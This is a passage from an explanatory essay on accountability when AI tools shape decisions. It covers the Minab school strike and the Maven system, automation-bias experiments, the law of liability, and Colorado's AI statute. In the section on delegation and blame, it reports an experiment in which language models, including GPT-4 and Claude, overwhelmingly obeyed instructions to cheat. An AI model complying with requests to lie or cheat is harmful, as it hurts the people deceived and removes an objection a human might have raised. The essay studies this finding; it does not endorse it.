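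The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the US military with intelligence on foreign forces, still listed the school building as part of the base. A preliminary military inquiry found that Central Command officers used the DIA's data to create the strike coordinates, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. The officers were wrong about what the building was, and the missiles apparently hit the building they had chosen, so more accurate missiles would not have saved anyone.

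A US intelligence analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays an investigation by the Los Angeles Times. The people preparing the strike never saw the note, and investigators also blamed computer systems that did not exchange data. Similarly, the people who acted on the gun alert at Kenwood High School had not seen that it had been cancelled.

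Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that military databases warned users, even those who had not found that note, that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" because they were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the alerts were part of the platform on which the military develops its targets, and came with instructions to re-verify old intelligence. An analyst who did so would presumably have looked at recent images and had a good chance of recognising a school.

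These warnings matter for deciding who was at fault. A commander who overrides a warning cannot easily claim he had no reason to doubt the record, as an officer could if he received a false record with no sign of a problem. But the Pentagon has not disclosed how many targets carried such a warning. If nearly all of them did, the commander would have learned very little about this target from its warning.

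### What the Maven Smart System does

Maven is Pentagon software, supplied by Palantir, that combines surveillance and other intelligence from many sources so that officers can find and compare possible targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the military relied on Maven to identify the most important targets in Iran and to help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Maven included Anthropic's Claude model and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

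A system like this can pass on someone else's mistake. If the DIA's record describes a building as naval, software that looks for naval buildings may recommend it, and the recommendation will be correct given that record. The developer of the model that scored Ana Petrov had the same defence.

Whether Maven recommended the school is disputed. In March more than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how extensively the military had used AI in the Iran strikes. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who said people had made the mistake, and concludes that the early speculation about AI was wrong. This fits the preliminary finding that officers created the coordinates from DIA data. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* reports that officials had been developing Iranian targets for several years, so they may have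 listed the site while the building still belonged to the base.

The Pentagon's unpublished report apparently gives AI a larger role. According to a Bloomberg article summarised in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), the report attributes the strike to flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. "Overreliance" might mean that officers accepted Maven's recommendation too readily, or that they expected the software to notice discrepancies that analysts used to look for. Semafor's sources could still be right that humans were to blame, since in either case people relied too much on a tool, but the sources don't explain why those people failed to check.

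One explanation is speed. The military reportedly added hundreds of potential targets to its lists in the weeks before the war, and Newswav relays the concern that analysts could not keep up. Semafor also acknowledges that automation could lead to deadly errors on a large scale, because it lets a military carry out more strikes.

An invented example shows how speed and warnings interact. Planners have 1,000 targets, five of which rest on false records. Checking a target takes an analyst two hours and catches 90% of errors. In one eight-hour day, 50 analysts can check 200 targets. The table gives the average number of false records that would remain.

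| What the analysts check | Time needed | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 targets chosen at random | 1 day | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| 200 targets with a warning, which include four of the five errors | 1 day | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| All 1,000 targets | 5 days | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Working faster reduces accuracy somewhat, but much less if analysts use the warnings to decide what to check first. The warnings are more valuable when the software is faster, so it matters a great deal that commanders reportedly bypassed them. AI could therefore have contributed to the deaths even if a person had put the school on the target list years earlier.

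### The duty to verify a target

The law of war allows attacks only on military objectives. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must "do everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. If they doubt whether a school is in military use, they must presume that it is not. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

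"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military circumstances. A commander whose troops are under fire may have only minutes to check a target. The commanders who approved the Minab strike were choosing targets for the opening of a campaign, and this target was a fixed building. It would seem weak to argue that they lacked time to recheck every record, because they could have struck the verified targets first and left the others for later.

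In March Hegseth alleged that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. A school can lose its protection if it is used for military purposes, but the preliminary inquiry described the Minab strike as a targeting mistake, not as a response to such use. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The organisation's Washington director, Sarah Yager, said the findings could not be "boiled down to a blameless mistake".

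In September, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes, including this one, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission classified the Minab strike as an indiscriminate attack. It considered the school "clearly identifiable" and said that the failure to update the targeting database "went beyond mere negligence", according to Crust News. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

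Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission rejected the possibility that a strike on the base had hit the school by accident, and concluded that the US had intentionally targeted the school building. This is consistent with the preliminary American finding, because the officers could have aimed at the building while believing it was part of the base. The mission's standard of "reasonable grounds" is lower than the proof a criminal court would need.

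### State responsibility and individual guilt

A state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces, and the state may have to pay compensation. The DIA's stale record and Central Command's decision to use it both count as the conduct of the United States, so the problem of many hands hardly arises for state responsibility. Enforcement is difficult because the International Court of Justice can generally hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and the United States can veto action by the UN Security Council.

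In a close precedent, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, killing three people. Planners using outdated maps and databases had mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav arms agency. The United States apologised and paid compensation. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, but nobody was prosecuted.

To convict a person of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove what that person knew or intended. Someone who attacks a school believing it is a naval building has not intentionally attacked a school. In *Galić* (2003), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence could not. The UN mission's phrase "beyond mere negligence" therefore matters, but the mission was describing the failure to update a database. Many people may have shared in that failure without any one of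 them being reckless.

| Person | What they relied on | What a prosecutor would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst responsible for the site record | Earlier entries and any updates that arrived | They knew of the school, or of a serious risk that the record was false, and left it alone |
| Officer who created the coordinates | The DIA's record | They had a specific reason to distrust the record and ignored it |
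| Commander who approved the strike | The target file and, reportedly, a warning that intelligence was old | They recognised a serious risk of hitting civilians and went ahead |
| Crew that launched the missiles | The coordinates | They knew what stood there |

The warning makes the case against the commander look strongest, but he could say that he expected a few outdated details, not a school. Old intelligence is often still correct, since most military bases stay in military use. A prosecutor would need to know the warning's exact wording, whether the commander saw it himself, and how often records with such warnings had turned out to be wrong.

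Military superiors can also be liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. This rule is of little use if the subordinates were merely careless, because it requires an underlying crime. Dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law, is less demanding because an officer can commit it through negligence. It would fit someone who was required to verify the record and did not, although the punishment would be for the missed check, not the deaths. The International Criminal Court has no automatic jurisdiction because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it.

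### The investigation and its consequences

By October 2026 the Pentagon had not publicly held anyone responsible. Cohen reports that its first two reviews of the strike were finished within a week and indicated that the US had hit the school. Normally, DIA analysts would then have examined all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered this third review. One US official said a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace it. Another source said both could have gone ahead at the same time.

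Some of Cohen's sources suspected a political motive. A year earlier, a DIA review had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job for reasons unrelated to Minab.

The general submitted his findings in April to Central Command, whose own officers had created the coordinates. Central Command held on to them, and an official said that the failures went back years and needed further examination. That may be true, but in the meantime only a handful of officers could read the interviews with those involved, so commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran could not learn from the mistake. In October, advisers to Hegseth reportedly told staff that the report would stay unpublished until after the November 3 elections.

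A Senate defence bill would try to force the investigation's release by withholding much of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until he hands over the unredacted version, according to WOKV. About two dozen senators also asked for a plan to prevent a similar strike, according to *Van Hollen Joins Gillibrand, Colleagues in Demanding Pentagon Release Long-Awaited Report*, from the Office of Sen. Van Hollen.

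The Pentagon has not announced any new rule for verifying old target records, and it has cut the staff who work on preventing civilian deaths. House members wrote in their October letter that Central Command's team has reportedly shrunk from more than ten people to one full-time employee, and that a centre Congress created to support such teams has gone from over thirty people to seven. It is uncertain whether a full team would have caught this error, but part of the programme's purpose was to locate schools near possible targets.

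## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch errors

An experiment can come close to rerunning a case like the arrest of Angela Lipps or the Minab strike with a different person checking the evidence. A researcher who knows which recommendations are wrong can count how many of them reviewers accept, and compare the results with what similar people decide without the recommendations. Recent experiments give little reason to rely on reviewers who have only the information given to the model, though reviewers with additional information seem to do better.

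### Lenders and recruiters with a biased model

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy. First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. Each did as many sums as possible in five minutes. Each also received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to repay. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. They earned more if the person they picked had done more sums or repaid more.

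About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "fair" model that did not. The researchers told the last two groups which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no detectable difference. The professionals followed both models equally, but neither very closely. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

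This weak influence still changed who was chosen. Without a model, the professionals tended to favour women. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model, which strongly favoured men, led male professionals to favour men. The generic model also shifted choices against Italian applicants. A small influence in one direction has little effect on a single choice, but the effect adds up over thousands of choices.

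The professionals also rejected a lot of good advice. Lenders working alone chose borrowers who repaid 109 units on average for every 100 lent. Lenders using the generic model did about as well (110), but the borrowers the model recommended repaid 120. The model would probably be less useful with new applicants than that gap suggests, because the researchers had trained it on the same 528 people. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the experiment, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount a machine's advice, and not automation bias.

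How much the professionals said they relied on the model did not predict how often they followed it. This is a reason to be cautious about written declarations like those in the UnitedHealth case, since a doctor can sincerely but mistakenly believe that a prediction does not affect her.

### When people follow bad advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found that people agreed much more closely with a biased model. They gave 528 people in the United States, mostly without much hiring experience, four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. Picking three of the four qualified candidates meant favouring one racial group by two to one. The table gives the results for well-paid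 jobs.

| The AI's advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards them | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased against them | 0% | 9% |

People resisted severe bias in the advice slightly and reproduced moderate bias almost exactly. Even those who rated the advice as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates when it was severely biased against white candidates than when they had no advice.

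The design made the AI's advice unusually influential. The four candidates were equally good, so following the AI never meant choosing a weaker one, and no single shortlist was wrong. The discrimination appeared only across many shortlists, so a recruiter reviewing one vacancy would not see it. The European professionals had clearer differences between candidates to weigh, and they were paid for good choices, which may be why they followed the advice so much less.

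Doctors can also be misled when there is a right answer. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors were offered unaltered suggestions, and the other half were offered suggestions with deliberate errors for three of the six patients. The abstract of *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the first group's top diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time and the second group's 76.1%. If the errors affected only the diagnoses of those three patients, the gap for them was about twice as large, at 29 points.

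No group in that trial worked without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none. A study of 223 health professionals suggests that it is. Incorrect AI advice pushed their accuracy well below its starting level, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

Experience helps reviewers catch an AI's errors, but perhaps less than one would hope. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then 12 of the next 40 wrong. Radiologists using a real product might become suspicious sooner at that error rate, or more complacent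 if errors were rarer.

Other studies find less automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that many of the studies that found automation bias used online workers, who had little reason to be careful. Experts doing tasks from their own jobs showed much weaker bias or none. The Pakistani doctors are only a partial exception because their patients were invented.

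Reviewers do not always defer to machines, but they are poor at telling good advice from bad. The second finding matters more for someone like Ana Petrov, because a reviewer who overrules the machine often but at random corrects few of its mistakes.

### What a reviewer achieves when most cases are innocent

Even a reviewer who can partly tell a model's correct decisions from its errors may leave most of the errors in place. Suppose an agency screens 10,000 benefit claims, 100 of which are fraudulent. Its model catches 95 of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, or 495. It classifies 95% of all claims correctly. But because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, 495 of the 590 flags, or 84%, are false.

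A reviewer examines all 590 people the model flagged. She correctly clears 99 of the 495 who are innocent, which matters a great deal to them, and mistakenly clears 5 of the 95 frauds. The agency then acts against the remaining 486 people, of whom 396 (81%) are innocent. She would have to clear 405 innocent people for half of the remaining suspects to be guilty. The agency could still truthfully announce that its model is 95% accurate and that a person reviews every flag.

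It might seem that a more accurate second check would solve the problem. If two checks each wrongly flag 5% of honest claims, people often assume that both will be wrong only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The correct rule is

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong)

The last term is 5% only if the second check's errors are independent of the first's. In that case, the second check would wrongly confirm about 25 of the 495 false flags.

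Now suppose that 400 of those flags come from a faulty wage database, and the second check uses the same database. It repeats all 400 mistakes, plus 5% of the other 95, or about 405 in total. The last term in the formula is then 405/495, or 82%, and both checks wrongly flag about 4.1% of honest claims instead of 0.25%.

| | Frauds flagged | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
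| Model alone | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| Model and the reviewer above | 90 | 396 | 81% |
| Model and an independent check | 90 | 25 | 22% |
| Model and a check that uses the same faulty database | 90 | 405 | 82% |

The second checks in the third and fourth rows are equally accurate and differ only in where their information comes from. The fourth row describes the situation of the officers who took the Minab coordinates from an old intelligence record, however carefully they worked.

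Even when a reviewer has her own information, automation bias can make her mistakes tend to coincide with the model's, because she decides partly by looking at its answer. In the CV experiment, people shown no advice favoured neither group, so they could have served as a fairly independent check, but when people saw the advice, they mostly repeated it.

### Ben Green's argument against compulsory review

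Many laws nevertheless treat a human reviewer as the main safeguard. Ben Green criticises this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Legislators let governments use algorithms on condition that a person oversees the decisions, and assume that this person will prevent serious injustices like those some algorithms have caused. If people can't do that, the condition makes a flawed tool look acceptable and reduces the scrutiny it receives without fixing the flaws. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm.

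Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, by the researchers behind the CV experiment, similarly argues that rules calling for a human in the loop are not enough in hiring.

The experiments support Green's premise that human review is often weak. They do not test his political claim that review makes officials and the public less critical of a tool. The GDPR offers some support for that claim, since it gives companies a legal reason to add a reviewer whether or not the reviewer catches errors.

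Defenders of oversight can reply that these experiments tested bad review, and that better-designed review would work. They can also argue that review has purposes besides catching errors. *Better Together*, a legal article on the EU's AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination. For instance, a person can listen to an applicant's explanation. But this requires that the applicant can reach the reviewer, and Petrov never spoke to the clerk.

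### A trial in which people and a model did better together

The best evidence for the reply comes from child protection. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial there that covered 4,681 children over 17 months. For randomly chosen households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to be removed from home within two years. For the other households, the teams worked as before.

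Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among the children whose teams could see the score. An index combining six types of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which only just met the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.046). The teams got better at choosing the children who were in danger, without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores.

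The model used the family's history with the agency but had no access to the new allegation, an important piece of information that the team read aloud before anyone looked up the score. The score summarised records that workers would otherwise have had to search, and their notes suggest that this let them pay more attention to what had changed in the family. Workers did not have to consult the score and could disregard it.

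The trial compared people who had a model with people who did not, so it is strong evidence that a model can help people. Oversight laws depend more on whether people make better decisions than the model would alone. Grimon and Mills could not test this directly, because letting the model decide alone was neither legal nor practical. They instead estimated what it would have done, and concluded that the teams probably did better.

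### Which changes to review help

The evidence therefore supports giving reviewers extra information more than any other improvement. This also fits the arithmetic, because a reviewer with a separate source can catch errors that the model cannot detect. Petrov's clerk might have caught the mistake if he had seen two dates of birth. Explaining the model's reasoning is a poor substitute, since it adds no new facts about the person. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

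Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer has had mixed results. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they moved across an important 25% threshold to agree with the AI only 67 times, correcting 29 mistakes and overturning 38 correct judgments. The AI's advice did slightly more harm than good, though a difference of nine could easily be chance. A reviewer who first decides every case alone also does all the work the model was supposed to save, which was Matthias's objection to having experts check every output.

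More time probably helps less than more information. Under time pressure, the pathology experts did not accept wrong advice more often, but their errors were larger when they accepted it. The Pakistani doctors had over 12 minutes per patient and were still misled. Reviewers still need enough time to look at what they are reviewing, and the 1.2 seconds reported at Cigna is not enough.

The effort it takes to disagree with an AI may matter more than the time reviewers have. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong one if doing so took extra work. A rule that makes reviewers write a reason for sending a file back, but lets them approve it with one click, therefore encourages approval. Requiring a reason for both would remove that difference, although reviewers might start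 pasting in the same sentence each time.

The effect of authority to override is harder to assess, because the experiments generally gave people full authority and did not compare them with people who lacked it. The European professionals used theirs freely, sometimes to favour the kind of applicant they preferred. No participant risked losing a job for disagreeing, as UnitedHealth's coordinators allegedly did. In interviews after the European experiment, 13 of the professionals generally put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. This suggests that formal authority has little effect if the employer makes clear which answer it wants.

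Several participants complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and monitoring the combined outcomes of human and machine. This recommendation seems sensible, but the experiment did not test it.

An employer could test its reviewers by occasionally inserting a recommendation it knows to be wrong, as the researchers in Pakistan did. This would cost less than arguing about a review afterwards. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes expert testimony as the only workable way, for now, to prove that automation bias affected a review. However, people may disagree about what the result would have been without the bias. Planted errors avoid this problem when the right answer is a matter of fact, such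 as whose debt is on file, but they are less useful when the question is which of two good candidates deserved the job.

### Delegation and blame

A machine can also change the behaviour of the people who give it instructions. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the first experiment, 597 people saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves and others had a machine report them.

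| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By giving the machine exact rules | About 75% |
| By choosing examples for it to learn from | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can do so without writing an explicit instruction to lie, such as "report a six when the die shows a two". A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same figures.

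The last figure should be read with care because the dial had seven positions and the researchers counted only one as honest, so a person choosing at random would have seemed honest just 14% of the time. However, their main findings also held when they measured the numbers reported instead. The stakes were a few cents, far less than a loan or a hospital bill, but the mechanism could plausibly operate in a company, where a manager can tell a developer to cut costs without specifying who should lose out.

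In another experiment, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or an AI model. They asked both for about the same amount of cheating. When the instruction was to cheat as much as possible, about half of the humans refused, although the researchers paid them to comply. The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly obeyed. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Replacing an employee with a model may therefore remove someone who would have objected. Adding a reviewer at the end will not fully make up for this if the reviewer sees only the results and not the model's instructions.

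Observers may then blame the reviewer more than the machine. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one had made an error, people blamed that one more, but when both had, they blamed the machine less. A reviewer who approves a model's mistake has also made an error, so the result suggests that a moral crumple zone could form even when people know the machine failed. But the imaginary crashes included no equivalent of the lender that set the cut-off or the employer that allowed 90 seconds per file, so the experiment cannot show how people would divide the blame among a developer, a deployer and a reviewer.

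## How the law divides liability among several contributors

When a court finds several parties at fault for one injury, it has to decide how much each owes based on its share of the fault. This is easy if they can all pay. If one is bankrupt, American states differ on whether the victim or the other defendants must bear its share. Colorado has written special rules for automated decisions, and the EU is about to make software companies liable for some kinds of harm without proof of fault.

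### One injury and three defendants

Leila Haddad, another invented person, arrives at a hospital with a serious infection. A records company has put someone else's normal blood test in her file. The hospital's model for ranking patients by urgency places her near the bottom, partly because of the test but mainly because the model underrates infections in people who take steroids. The developer knew about this flaw and told nobody. The hospital has told its nurses to follow the ranking and gives them no time to examine waiting patients. Haddad waits nine hours and loses a leg.

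A jury values her loss at $1,000,000. It assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the hospital and 10% to the records company. By then the developer is insolvent and uninsured, so it can pay nothing.

Haddad's claim is for negligence. She has to prove that each defendant owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure was a proximate cause of her injury, which is the requirement that protected CoreLogic. Judges sometimes assess reasonable care with a test that the American judge Learned Hand stated in 1947. A defendant should have taken a precaution if

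B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the developer could have fixed the flaw for $50,000, and that leaving it alone created a 10% chance of a $1,000,000 loss. The expected loss was $100,000, so the developer should have paid for the fix.

The example involves a physical injury because, under negligence law, a company whose carelessness costs a stranger money usually owes them nothing unless it also injured them or damaged their property. Someone in Ana Petrov's position therefore has to rely on statutes such as the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures for keeping files accurate.

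The percentages come from comparative fault. If all three defendants could pay, they would pay $600,000, $300,000 and $100,000, and Haddad would receive the full $1 million. Because the developer is insolvent, how much Haddad receives depends on which state's law applies.

| Rule | Hospital pays | Records company pays | Haddad receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
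| Joint and several liability, with the hospital bearing the developer's share | $900,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with both companies sharing it | $750,000 | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| California's mixed rule | $570,000 | $190,000 | $760,000 |

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own percentage, so Haddad loses the insolvent developer's $600,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full amount from any defendant, which can then ask the others to contribute. In the second row, the hospital has paid her in full and recovers only the records company's 10%. In the third, the hospital and the records company split the developer's $600,000 in proportion to their fault, 3 to 1.

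California applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as medical bills, and several liability to pain and suffering. If $600,000 of Haddad's loss is economic, she receives the full $600,000 and 40% of the remaining $400,000.

The usual argument for joint and several liability is that an innocent victim should not bear a loss when someone who helped cause it can pay. The usual objection is that it can be harsh on minor contributors. If the hospital were bankrupt too, the records company would owe $1,000,000 even though it was only 10% at fault. Most states have abolished or restricted the rule since the 1980s, partly for this reason.

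Haddad might also be partly at fault. Suppose the 10% belonged to her instead of the records company, because she had forgotten to list her steroids on a form. With the developer insolvent, she would receive $900,000 under joint and several liability and $300,000 under several liability. A few states would give her nothing, because they still bar negligence claims by anyone even slightly at fault.

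The nurse who followed the ranking is not in the table because the hospital would pay for her mistakes. An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work. An employee who serves as a moral crumple zone can lose her job or reputation, but she seldom has to pay the damages.

### What an indemnity changes

An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's liability. If the hospital had given the developer one, and everyone could pay, Haddad would still receive $1,000,000, but the hospital would bear $900,000 of it. An indemnity from the developer to the hospital would become worthless when the developer went bankrupt.

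Indemnities also affect whether anyone prevents the injury. Without one, the developer expects to pay 60% of the $100,000 expected loss, or $60,000, so the $50,000 fix saves it money. With an indemnity, the developer expects to pay nothing. The hospital now has a reason to pay for the fix, but it does not know the flaw exists.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In August 2025, a Florida jury divided fault for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla, the car's manufacturer. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site Electrek, describes the case. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously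 injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla blamed McGee, who had been overriding the car's cruise control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

The jury set compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses, at about $129 million. Florida generally applies several liability, so Tesla owes its own share of about $43 million but not McGee's share of $86 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum.

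The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, or 74% of all the damages, although the jury assigned it a third of the fault. Punitive damages can give a company a strong reason to change a product even when the jury mostly blames a human, but a plaintiff has to prove conduct much worse than ordinary negligence to get them.

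Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. The effect of the limit would depend on which compensatory figure the court used. Three times Tesla's own share would be about $128 million, which would reduce the total to about $170 million, but three times the whole compensatory award would be $387 million, so the limit would have no effect. The appeal appears to be undecided. A Florida bill to restrict the liability of companies that make such systems stalled in committee in March, though its sponsor can reintroduce it.

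Like the reviewers in the other cases, McGee was supposed to catch the system's errors. But he had full authority to override it and needed only to look at the road, so it seems reasonable that he received most of the blame. A clerk who cannot see the relevant record has a much better excuse for missing an error.

### Which decisions Colorado's law covers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027 about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. According to *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026), legislators dropped the earlier law's duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and its compulsory risk programmes and annual impact assessments.

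The new law covers a tool if its output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or limiting the options. Workday's ratings would probably qualify even if a recruiter made every final choice. Marmor and colleagues point out that the definition also covers systems that only check whether an answer falls within a permitted range, so CoreLogic's CrimSAFE might qualify too.

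California's new regulations on automated decisions, which also apply from January 1, 2027, have a higher threshold for coverage. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover a tool only if a business uses it without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Petrov's clerk would fail this test, so the regulations would cover the lender despite his approval. In Colorado the lender would be covered even if the clerk did his job well.

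Colorado's law exempts some of the decisions described earlier. Most of its duties do not apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, which include health insurers, so a patient whose coverage ended because of a tool like nH Predict would gain little from it. Colorado's law also excludes activities related to fraud prevention. David Osei's lender might therefore argue that it need not tell him about the vendor's fraud score, although he could reply that the lender used the score to judge his creditworthiness.

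The attorney general can write rules on what "materially influence" means. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, describes a draft from October. The draft presumes that an output influenced a decision if the output was about the person affected, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision matched it. The deployer can rebut this presumption by showing, for instance, that the reviewer independently examined substantial information.

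Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, and the objection has some merit. If a tool and a recruiter each independently reject 80% of applicants, the tool will have rejected 80% of the people the recruiter rejects. The presumption would then apply to most rejections even though the tool made no difference. But only the employer has evidence of how the recruiter decided. The EU's "draws strongly" test raises the same problem of proof, which Colorado's presumption would largely remove. A better rule might keep the presumption but expressly let employers rebut it with records showing that recruiters often disagreed with the tool.

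The Chamber also wants the attorney general to exempt tools that apply fixed human criteria, such as a cut-off. That would probably exempt CrimSAFE and leave tenants with fewer rights against the kind of tool used to refuse Mikhail Arroyo.

### The notice and the right to a review

After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. The deployer doesn't have to name the tool or its developer in this notice, but must explain how to request those names, along with the tool's version number and the types and sources of the personal data. A person who doesn't make a request may therefore never learn who built the tool.

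The attorney general's first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require much more detail. A deployer would have to give the main reasons, disclose any score it relied on, and, if asked, name every data source, including the original source behind a data broker. Petrov would learn her score of 588 and could find out which supplier had sold the lender the record of a false debt. Crenshaw reports that the October draft keeps the requirement to name sources. He argues that the law requires only categories and that large companies cannot trace every source. The law mentions both "sources" and "categories", so requiring deployers to name sources seems a fair reading. The practical objection is stronger for data that have passed through several brokers.

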